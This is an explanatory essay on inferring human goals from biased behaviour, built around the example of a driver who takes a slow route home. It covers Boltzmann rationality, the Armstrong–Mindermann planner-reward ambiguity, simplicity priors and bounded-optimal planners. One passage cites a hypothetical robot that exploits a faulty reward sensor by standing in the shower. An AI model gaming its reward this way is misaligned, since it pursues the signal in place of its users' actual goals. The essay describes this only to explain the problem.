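# Models of limited human planning as priors for inferring human goals, and the assumption that those goals match evolutionary fitness

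## What it means to infer goals from imperfect behaviour

Inferring goals from behaviour means working out what people want by watching what they do. Economists do this when they estimate preferences from purchases, and social networks do it when they choose posts based on a user's past clicks. An AI system that acts on a person's behalf also needs some account of what that person wants, and few people could write one out. Behaviour is an imperfect guide because people make mistakes, often the same ones repeatedly. A system that infers goals therefore also needs a model of how people act on their wants, including the mistakes they make. One proposal derives this model from evolution, assuming that human biases result from a limited brain making the best use of its resources in the environments where humans evolved.

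### A slow route home

A woman drives home from work each evening by a route that takes five minutes longer than the fastest one. She may like the road, which runs along a river. She may never have heard of the faster route, or she may have picked this one in her first week and not thought about it since.

Such drivers are common. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) tracked cars in Minneapolis–St. Paul by GPS and found that only about 34% of trips followed the quickest route exactly. For commuting trips, which are usually longer, the share was 13.5%. In almost 90% of cases the detour added less than five minutes, though the average commute in the area took only 24. The GPS data don't show why drivers take these detours. Some may drop off a child or stop for coffee too briefly for the tracking to register, and some may value something about the route other than speed.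 Others misjudge travel times or don't know the road network well.

Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023) gave the third explanation, too little thought, a precise form in *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*. They reanalysed an experiment in which people walked a set route through a virtual maze five times and then had to find their own way between landmarks. The analysis treats following the learned route as effortless and counts every departure from it as mental effort, measured in bits. Some participants who took the long way round were optimal by this measure, because finding a shorter path would have taken more planning than they did. Participants told only to reach the goal also put in more effort where a shortcut would save more. On this account, a slow route can be a sensible choice when finding a faster one takes mental effort.

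Ordinary observers give much the same explanations. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed people a map on which a man heads towards a vegetarian cafe but ends up in a donut shop, even though a nearer branch of the shop was open. Asked to explain this, people wrote that he preferred the farther branch, did not know about the nearer one, or had meant to go to the cafe but gave in to temptation.

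How to help the driver depends on which explanation is right. A driver who loves the river wants to be left alone, but one who has never heard of the faster road would want to know about it.

### Rewards, planners and policies

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define three terms for this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A *reward function* represents a person's goals formally by giving each state and action a number for how much the person wants it. A *policy* is a full description of what the person would do in every situation. A *planner* is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality, including false beliefs and forgetfulness.

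A *planner-reward pair* is one candidate explanation of behaviour. At least three pairs explain the driver's slow route: a competent planner with a reward for river views, a planner with an outdated map and a reward for getting home early, and a planner that reuses old routes and has the same reward for getting home early. Watching her commute cannot distinguish them. Watching her in other situations might help, since a new map would change her route under the second explanation but perhaps not under the third. However, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of the policy does not determine the pair.

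*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes its usual form as a search for a reward function under which the behaviour is approximately optimal. Bayesian inverse planning, a closely related method, starts with a model of a planner that may have limits and uses it to infer which goals would have led that planner to behave as observed.

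A system that copies the driver's policy will take the slow road too. To do better than she does, it has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes, and pursue only what she wants. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, an overview of the field, describes the hope of inferring the mistakes and the goals together, then discarding the mistakes. It adds that nobody can do this without further assumptions.

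### Noisy rationality and its weakness

The commonest assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better actions more often, and their random errors become rarer as the difference in value grows. In symbols,

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, counting the reward the person can expect later as well as at once, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the person always picks the best action.

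The formula is attractive because it allows for error, which an assumption of perfect choice does not, and needs only one extra number. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it can also be justified as a model of limited thought, in which an agent must spend energy to find out which option is best.

The model's weakness is that it treats each error as independent. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the driver's two routes differ by 2 units of value. On any given evening, she takes the slow road with probability 0.12 if she wants to be home early and 0.88 if she likes the river. One evening on the slow road therefore favours the river by a factor of about 7, and four evenings favour it by $e^8$, or roughly 3,000. A system that began with odds of 100 to 1 that she wants to get home early would end with odds of about 30 to 1 that she prefers the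 river. If she has simply never reconsidered her route, the system has counted one old decision as four independent pieces of evidence.

Lowering $\beta$ does not correct the inference. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses by coin toss, so the probability of four slow evenings in a row is 1 in 16 (about 0.06), compared with 0.60 if she likes the river. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a similar result from simulations of people with common biases. It compares three methods: $\beta$ fixed at 1, $\beta$ fitted to the person, and a perfect model of the person's bias. Fitting $\beta$ helped, but it could not always replace a model of a systematic bias.

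The same flaw leads to bad predictions even when the goals are already known. In an example from Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, a person walks to work by route A four days running, although route B scores higher on the reward function the system has been given. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B on day five with high confidence, because it treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential formula to whole policies rather than single trips, so their model predicts that a person who has settled on route A will probably stay with it. This improves the forecast but does not by itself reveal what the person wants, since the experiments take the reward function as known. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that a better model of behaviour will also improve the inference of rewards.

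A model can predict behaviour accurately and still infer the wrong goals. Evans and colleagues give the case of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that predicts the next cigarette perfectly may still be wrong about what this person values. In a small test, they also describe an agent that eats at a donut chain twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, taking a long route to the cafe that avoids passing a donut shop. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues allows for agents who overweight rewards close at hand and may know this about themselves, so the detour counts as evidence. It gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed that it does. Both figures are close to even odds, so the test hardly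 establishes what the agent wants, but it does show that changing the assumed planner can reverse the preference inferred from the same behaviour.

### Where a better planner might come from

If one fixed planner is too crude, a system can consider many and weigh them. The probability of a policy, given a reward function, is then a sum over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

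The last term, $P(p)$, is the *planner prior*, the probabilities the system assigns to different planners before it observes the person. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that without it the left-hand side is undefined. The system therefore cannot learn from the person's behaviour until someone specifies which planners are plausible.

In the driver example, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the system also considers a planner that picks a route at random on the first evening and then repeats its last choice with probability 0.95. Under this planner, four slow evenings have a probability of 0.43, whatever the driver wants. If the system initially treats the habit planner and the Boltzmann planner as equally likely, the evidence favours "likes the river" over "wants to be home early, but runs on habit" by a factor of only about 1.4, down from 3,000. That is too weak to overturn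 the system's initial belief that commuters want to get home.

Nothing so far justifies assuming the habit planner, however. One could list known biases and give each some weight, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a list is only as good as present psychology and may leave out something important. The result would be *misspecification*, a mismatch between the planner model used for inference and how the person really plans. One could also measure people's limits directly. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) infers the limits on a person's planning from their actions, and notes that most work of this kind infers goals, beliefs or preferences instead. Both approaches lack a principle for predicting which mistakes people will make, but evolution might provide one.

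### Fitness and what organisms want

*Fitness* here means an organism's expected contribution of gene copies to later generations, including copies carried by relatives. Biologists do not agree on a single way to measure it. According to *Individuals’ expected genetic contributions to future generations*, a study of wild song sparrows, the closest thing to a consensus is that the fittest individuals are those who leave the most descendants in a population at some future point. The idea of counting relatives comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. His *inclusive fitness*, as described in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, adds up the effects of an organism's behaviour on reproductive success, weighting each effect by relatedness. By this measure, helping a full sister raise two more children counts as much as raising one more child of one's own.

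A *proximate goal* is something an organism is built or learns to want, such as food, warmth, status or the safety of a child, whatever its effect on fitness today. Proximate goals often served fitness in the past, which is why selection favoured them, but they do not aim at fitness and can stop serving it. For example, people who grow up in close contact tend to feel no sexual interest in each other later. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) attribute this to an evolved mechanism that treats early familiarity as a sign of kinship. Among human ancestors, this mechanism prevented inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children were raised together in small groups, it led adults to pass over suitable partners.

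### The proposal and the two objections to it

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the evolutionary proposal in one paragraph at the end of their survey of related work. They suggest that research on *resource rationality*, the use of whatever mental strategy best balances the quality of decisions against the time and effort of thinking, and similar ideas might allow irrational behaviour to be redefined as rational in an "ancestral" distribution of environments. In those environments, the agent gets as much reward as it can, given limits on its computation or a penalty for using it. Many biases would then be computationally optimal in some environments, and the theory would provide priors on human planning.

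Tooby and Cosmides define a species' ancestral environment as a statistical composite of the conditions its ancestors met, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they mattered for fitness, so "ancestral" need not mean the savannah. Suppose that in this composite good paths seldom changed and planning took time that a forager needed for other things. A planner that reuses old routes might then do better than one that recalculates every evening, and a system would have a reason to expect the driver to act from habit that didn't depend on observing her.

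After stating the idea, Armstrong and Mindermann reject it in one sentence. They object that it seems extremely difficult to do and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case".

They assert the second objection without arguing for it, and they don't return to it in the rest of the paper or its appendices. Their reasoning is probably that a bias can only be optimal for some goal, and that if natural selection tuned the human planner, that goal was fitness. The theory would then describe a planner that is good at spreading genes, and treating its reward function as the person's own would mean assuming that people want to spread their genes. Tooby and Cosmides had already called it a "seductive error" to mistake the goal of evolution, itself only a figure of speech, for the goal of the organism.

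The proposal may not make that error, despite what the sentence suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann write that the agent optimises *its* rewards, which could be food and safety as easily as fitness. The objection holds only if a planner shaped by selection for fitness must also have fitness as its reward function.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are less pessimistic. They recommend resource rationality as a source of priors on human planning, and they think such priors may avoid the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. They cite work that explains habit as a way to avoid effortful planning under time pressure, which fits the driver well. Their argument relies on the limits of human computation and does not appeal to ancestral environments, so it leaves open how much the proposal needs evolution, if at all.

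Carried out in full, the proposal is a procedure with six steps:

1. Set the limits. Someone has to say which computations a human brain can perform and what they cost, since a planner with unlimited time would check every road home. The limits should also yield biases that psychologists actually find.
2. Choose the environments, with their frequencies, over which the planner has to do well. A habit that pays where paths are stable is a plain mistake where they change weekly.
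3. Choose the objective by which to score the planner, whether fitness, proximate goals or something else. The second objection belongs to this step.
4. Build the prior, by giving more probability to planners that score well within the limits.
5. Infer the goals, by combining that prior with what the person does and computing which reward functions are probable.
6. Check the result against evidence that played no part in the inference, because the planner model will be wrong somewhere and the error may have passed into the goals.

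## Why behaviour and simplicity do not settle what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether watching a person for long enough could rule out every wrong explanation of their behaviour, making a planner prior unnecessary. They take the most favourable case, in which the observer already knows the person's entire policy and how the world responds to every action, so further watching would add no information.

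Older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Some are harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences in the same order. Others disappear with more observation if the observer knows how the person plans. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that watching someone in two environments determines the rewards up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two.

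An observer who knows less about the planner can infer much less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what to do. The observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. In general, the observer can then infer only which action the person prefers in each state. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can also bound the error in the inferred rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer while assuming nothing about the planner.

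### Any goal fits any behaviour

Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

The driver from the previous section could therefore want anything. Even if she wanted to get home as late as possible, some planner would turn that goal into exactly the routes she takes. Her policy restricts the planner a little, because the planner must be able to produce it, but it doesn't restrict the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

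A cautious system might accept that it cannot know her goals and look for a way of helping that does reasonably well whatever they are. A result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, limits what such caution can achieve. Write $\sigma$ for the system's own policy. Its *regret* under a reward function $R$ is the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn and the reward that $\sigma$ earns. For every $\sigma$,

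$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\sigma',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma', R)$$

so some reward function makes $\sigma$ at least half as bad as the worst policy could ever be.

The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let $R$ be the reward function with the largest gap, $D$, between its best and worst policies. Under $R$, the system's policy falls short of the best by some amount $x$. Under $-R$, the worst policy becomes the best, and the system's policy falls short of it by $D - x$. The two shortfalls add up to $D$, so at least one is $D/2$ or more.

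Everitt and colleagues studied a different problem, a machine whose reward signal may be wrong. They imagine a household robot that gets the maximum reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. If any reading could be false, the robot has as much reason to distrust the reading it gets for baking cakes as the one it gets in the shower. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the unknown planner takes the place of the faulty sensor. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published their paper, remarked that adapting the theorem had not taken much work.

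The bound describes the worst case across all reward functions, however implausible, including one under which the driver wants to crash. A system that assigned very low probability to such reward functions could do far better on average than the bound suggests. The theorem is therefore an argument for using a prior, and the obvious candidate is one that favours simple explanations.

### Three pairs that reproduce the behaviour and explain nothing

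Suppose the driver faces only two situations: she takes the river road on clear evenings and the highway on rainy ones. A sensible observer would guess that she likes the view and sees no point in the detour when rain hides it. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy, including hers. Each is a *degenerate pair*, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour without explaining it.

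| Planner | Clear: river | Clear: highway | Rain: river | Rain: highway | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards and follows a fixed list |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

The indifferent planner contains the instruction "river if clear, highway if raining" and would follow it under any reward function. It can therefore be paired with a reward of zero everywhere, which would mean that she wants nothing.

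If we model the person as a greedy planner, the reward function contains all the information about her behaviour. It assigns 1 to whatever she does and 0 to anything else. Under this model, she is perfectly rational and wants only to act exactly as she does.

The anti-greedy pair reverses both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair. Its reward function penalises whatever she does, and its planner always picks the most heavily penalised action. On this account, she hates the river on clear evenings and the highway in the rain, and she chooses them because she plans so badly that she always picks what she hates most.

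All three explanations predict the same behaviour tomorrow, but they imply very different ways to help her. If she wants nothing, no route is better than another. If she wants only to do what she does, she never makes a mistake and nobody can help her. If she always picks the wrong route, a helper should send her down the highway on clear evenings and along the river in the rain.

### Why short descriptions do not help

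In ordinary machine learning, a preference for simplicity gets around theorems of this kind. The original no-free-lunch results show that if every way of labelling the data is equally likely, every learning method scores 50% on average on unseen yes-or-no cases. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a preference for simple labellings is enough to learn from data that are in fact simple. One might expect the same preference to rule out the anti-greedy driver.

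Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A simplicity prior gives more probability to objects with shorter programs, typically halving the probability with each extra bit of program length. They argue in three steps that this prior doesn't remove the degenerate pairs.

1. Take any pair that fits the behaviour, including the shortest one. Running its planner on its reward function yields the policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with a short addition.
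2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs with another short addition. The indifferent planner needs only "ignore the input and do this", and the greedy planner's reward function needs only "pay 1 for doing this".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.

In Proposition 7, Armstrong and Mindermann state that if the programming language can carry out these conversions using at most $c$ bits, every degenerate pair lies within $c$ bits of the minimum. They call such a language *$c$-reasonable*. The condition is necessary because one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs an enormously long program. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann settle for a $c$ that seems intuitively low.

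The size of $c$ matters because, under a prior that halves with each bit, a gap of 10 bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times less probable than another. The NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted version asked for an upper limit on the constants, since the result would mean little if they were large, but the published paper gives no number. Proposition 7 thus shows that simplicity does not rule out the degenerate pairs by a wide margin, which is weaker than showing that simplicity favours them.

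For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the reward function it receives and then proceeds as $p$ would, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$. By Proposition 8, if a planner and a reward function explain the driver's behaviour, the opposite planner and the opposite reward function explain it equally well, and the two pairs differ in complexity by at most $c$ bits. Similarly, a chess program that picks the move with the highest score plays the same game if its programmer flips the sign of every score and has it pick the lowest. Neither version is obviously the original, so there is little reason to expect a simplicity prior to favour the right one. A system that inferred the wrong reward function of the two and maximised it would be minimising the driver's true reward.

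Opposite goals can also explain the same act without any perverse planner. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice plays poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. Someone who could read the program in her head might see which estimate she used, but only if they already knew which part of the program represented the cards and which represented Bob.

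Changing the measure of simplicity does not clearly help. The planners in the evolutionary proposal save on computation, so it is natural to penalise explanations for running time as well as length. The indifferent planner avoids this penalty because it does not use the reward function and runs about as fast as the policy. The two greedy planners also avoid it if a planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex does not help either. An explanation could use the indifferent planner on rainy evenings and the greedy one on clear evenings, dividing the content between planner and reward function in any proportion.

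The proofs are about Kolmogorov complexity and variants of it that count running time, and no practical system computes these measures. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote, in a note introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, that the proof does not clearly extend to the simplicity penalties that machine learning uses in practice. He still took the proof as a hint that those penalties would fail too.

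### The conjecture about the sensible pair

Nothing so far rules out the sensible pair being the shortest of all. A simplicity prior would lead a system away from the sensible pair only if that pair were noticeably longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is (Conjecture 9) and defend this with informal arguments.

The first argument is that a sensible account of human error needs a lot of detail. For example, people who have just written down the last digits of their social security number offer more for goods when the digits are high, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. A full planner would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, including why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail. Judged by the rewards they are paired with, the indifferent and greedy planners never err,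 and the anti-greedy planner errs by the same amount every time.

Judgements about error also vary. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which answer to a puzzle is rational, and the order of questions can change what someone reports about their own values. Which pair of goals and planning model seems sensible therefore depends partly on who is judging, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and have not found one.

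Armstrong later condensed these points in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, which has as its main claim that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's policy. Armstrong (2021) gives an example in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, where someone bids for chocolate in an auction in which the best strategy is to bid one's true value. The bids rise and fall with a random number that the auctioneer mentions first, and they are higher for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer calls "sweet", than for dark, which he calls "sour".

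Suppose someone bids more for milk chocolate described as "sweet" than for dark chocolate, and hearing a number beforehand moves their bids closer to that number. The number's effect could be a bias, or the bidder could enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The bidder could prefer milk chocolate, prefer dark chocolate but be misled by the word "sweet", or prefer dark chocolate but enjoy chocolate more when it has a pleasant name. Combining the two explanations of the number with the three explanations of the chocolate gives six pairs of a planner (how the bidder chooses) and a reward (what the bidder wants), all of which produce the same bids.

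More experiments may not settle whether a bidder is prone to anchoring or enjoys matching their bid to a number. One could, for example, let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching should pick a low one and get the pleasure for less money, while someone who knows they are prone to anchoring should pick what they honestly think the item is worth. If the bidder picks their honest valuation, the pleasure theory can explain that choice only by adding another, rather odd pleasure. Armstrong argues that this pleasure looks odd only to people who already assume that bidders want money and can recognise a bias in themselves. Without those assumptions, "fully rational, with peculiar tastes" may remain the shorter description however many experiments one runs.

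### Could the sensible pair be the simplest after all?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that these arguments do not establish the conjecture. They show that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, so even the shortest program that produces it will be long. That program may work by running a sensible planner on a sensible reward function. If so, the indifferent planner would need to contain the sensible pair, plus some extra code, to generate its fixed list, and a search for the shortest explanation would find the sensible pair first.

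He also argued that the same reasoning would imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws acting on initial conditions, and this division has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be empty and the law could list everything that ever happens, or the initial conditions could be the list and the law could do nothing. By the steps of Proposition 7, both versions are nearly as short as the shortest account.

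Armstrong answered the first point by comparing two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and the other into the same picture and a second, intricate one. The second file must be larger unless the intricate picture follows easily from the shared one. The shared picture represents the policy, and the intricate one represents the full account of where and by how much the person errs. Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes its conclusion, since the errors would follow easily if the sensible pair generated the behaviour. Armstrong granted that this was possible, but he took the fact that nobody had found a simple derivation as evidence against it.

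That is a fair point, but failure to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists. Nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour by any method. The NeurIPS reviewer first called a version of the same claim a strong assumption without justification, then found the written defence convincing, but the claim remains a conjecture.

Armstrong replied that in physics, scientists mostly want predictions, and a degenerate account predicts as well as a sensible one. But a system designed to improve on human choices needs the reward function itself. Kokotajlo pointed out that scientists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, such as whether anyone would have fired nuclear missiles if someone had published the launch codes. Under the law that merely lists events, the answer is always that history would have been the same, because changing the initial conditions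 has no effect.

Armstrong has the stronger argument here, because a policy already covers situations that never arise. An observer who knows the driver's policy can work out what she would do if the river road flooded, and still not know whether she likes rivers. This difference between predicting behaviour and knowing what someone wants also explains why Proposition 8 is not a problem in physics. A physical theory with two cancelling minus signs makes the same predictions as the theory without them, and no one needs to know either sign on its own. But the sign of a reward function determines what a system maximising it will do.

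Shah argued that if many pairs of planner and reward function are about as complex as the correct one, the correct one will probably not be the shortest unless there is some special connection between being correct and being shortest. He thought such a connection plausible in physics, where a simple law may really be at work whatever the initial conditions, but he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. Kokotajlo answered that an explanation made by adding a twist to a simpler one is always slightly longer, so a search for the shortest would pass over it. This rules out the indifferent planner if the sensible pair is already the shortest, which Shah doubted.

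Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity would not be enough, for a reason close to Shah's. A mature science of the brain would probably describe behaviour with many interacting parts, none of them labelled "goals" or "planning". People would then have to argue about which parts a helper should serve and which it should correct. Armstrong treats this division as an interpretation from the start. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating an object as an agent with beliefs and desires because that helps to predict it.

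The exchange does not affect Theorem 1 or the regret bound, but it weakens the case that simplicity actively favours degenerate pairs. Simplicity might even lead a system to the mechanism behind the driver's choices. But it would still give no reason to prefer that mechanism to its mirror image, and it would not identify which part of the mechanism is what she wants.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

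People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning that they favour one planner-reward pair over another even though both produce the same policy. A planner prior derived from evolution would be a normative assumption, because it specifies in advance which departures from perfect choice count as limits on thinking.

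Armstrong's main example is regret in the everyday sense. A coin toss decides whether someone receives a sword or a phone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. These statements are only more behaviour, and they also fit a person who wants the phone and enjoys saying the opposite. A system that assumes expressed regret is sincere can conclude that the person prefers the sword.

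Even then, one strange explanation remains. The person may want the sword, want to hide this, and be so bad at lying that every attempt comes out as the truth. To address this, Armstrong lets the person take actions that affect their odds of getting the sword. If they try to get it and also say they want it, the simplest remaining account is that they are competent at both getting swords and talking about them. Rival accounts are longer because they need one kind of competence for actions and another for speech. With the assumption about regret in place, simplicity therefore helps to identify what the person wants.

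The assumption that what people say reflects what they want is only roughly true. Someone thanking a beloved but formal relative for a gift may well hide their disappointment. A system could ask people when to trust such statements, but *Normative assumptions* notes that people can also mislead or be mistaken in their answers. A database of known lies has the same problem, because people have to label the lies.

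People also disagree about how many assumptions a system needs. One reader of Armstrong's informal version suggested that a few obvious ones would be enough. For example, a man who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich evidently did not want to stab himself, and that alone rules out a large share of absurd reward functions. Armstrong agreed that such assumptions rule out a great many reward functions, but he doubted that a handful would leave only safe ones. He expected that anyone who kept adding assumptions until only the right answer remained would have written out that answer by hand. He was more hopeful about a system that already understands human concepts. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, he suggests that telling such a system to treat a body of psychological research as roughly true might be nearly enough.

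Psychology would have to supply a view of what people care about, and whether a response counts as a bias depends largely on that view. *Normative assumptions* describes three sales in which something unrelated to the product changes what a buyer will pay. In the first, the buyer has heard a random number. In the second, the seller has insulted or complimented the buyer. In the third, the seller does the same, but the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong calls the first response a bias and the third perfectly rational, and places the second somewhere between. The change in price could be the same each time, but he judges the cases differently because he thinks people care about their dignity and reputation and do not care about random numbers.

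## Specifying a planner that does the best it can within limits

The evolutionary proposal starts by specifying the limits on thinking. A modeller can then work out how the best planner within those limits would behave, including the mistakes it would make, before observing anyone's behaviour.

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he set out in 1955 to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. His best-known suggestion was *satisficing*, or searching until some option is good enough. For certain problems one can calculate how high to set the standard, but that calculation assumes satisficing and doesn't explain why a person would plan that way.

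### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995) turned the idea into a definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They start from perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected value at every moment. No real machine can do this outside trivial environments, because calculating takes time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose because its time ran out. One could instead require the agent to do the best amount of thinking before each move, but working out that amount also takes computation and is often harder than choosing the move.

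Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that a machine $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, E)$ be the value of what happens when the machine runs program $l$ in environment $E$. A *bounded-optimal* program is one that does best on average over the environments:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_E P(E)\, V(l, M, E)$$

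The world keeps changing while the program runs, so slow programs score badly without any separate penalty. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules. Some program therefore always meets the standard, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify the one for chess.

They can find the best program for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail. A machine reads the address on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish. Which one is best for this machine depends on when letters arrive. If a letter arrives every 8 seconds, the 7-second procedure is best. If one arrives every 6 seconds, the 5-second procedure is best. If the next letter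 is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the three procedures are worth 0.16, 0.25 and 0.21 when run alone, so the 5-second one is again the best of the three.

### From machines to minds

*Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) uses the same definition to explain human behaviour. The machine becomes a hypothesis about the mind, including, for example, the size of its memory, the noise in its senses and the time each mental step takes. The researcher computes the best program for that machine and compares its behaviour with people's. The paper also distinguishes the environments to which a program is adapted from the one in which researchers observe it. A program can be the best possible in the first and still do badly in the second, as the evolutionary proposal requires.

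The proposal separates the effort of finding the best program from the effort of running it. The person only has to run the program. The driver can reuse old routes without ever having worked out that this saves effort, because she may have acquired the strategy through evolution, learning or imitation. The researcher, however, does have to find the best program, which is much of what makes the proposal difficult to apply.

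*Resource rationality* puts an explicit price on thinking. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, define the value of a computation $c$ as

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{B \mid c}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) \mid B\big]\Big] - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

where $B$ is what the person believes after the computation and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The first term is the expected value of the action that will look best once the thinking is done. Thinking therefore pays only if it might change what the person does, and by enough to cover its cost. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat that cost as an opportunity cost, since time and attention spent on one decision are not available for later ones. They also relax the standard: a person's strategy need only be the best one given what evolution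 and experience have revealed about the environment.

The three definitions have a common form:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim D}\big[\, U(l, E) - C(l, E) \,\big]$$

Specifying a planner that does the best it can within limits requires four inputs. The machine $M$ determines which programs are possible, and $C$ is the penalty for running them. The environment distribution $D$ gives the situations and their frequencies, and the objective $U$ scores the results. In bounded optimality $C$ is zero, because delay already lowers $U$. A modeller who also subtracts a penalty for time risks counting the same loss twice.

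The formula gives one program for each objective. If the objective is a person's own reward function, repeating the calculation for every possible reward function gives a planner. If the objective is fitness, the formula gives a single program that selection would favour, but the goals it contains are still unknown.

### How far ahead to look

Suppose the driver can improve her choice of route by looking further ahead, but each further step helps half as much as the one before. If she looks $d$ steps ahead, her choice is worth $10(1 - 0.5^d)$. The table shows the value that remains after subtracting a penalty for thinking.

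| Steps ahead | Value of the choice | Net value at cost 1 per step | Net value at cost 2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 | **3.5** |
| 3 | 8.75 | **5.75** | 2.75 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 5.38 | 1.38 |

She should look three steps ahead if each step deducts 1 from her payoff, but only two if each deducts 2, because the third step adds 1.25 before the deduction. Russell and Subramanian prove a general version of this result. When each unit of time deducts a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the deduction for its running time.

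A planner that looks only two steps ahead will overlook a traffic jam at the third step every evening. Unlike the Boltzmann model, a depth limit explains all these errors with one cause.

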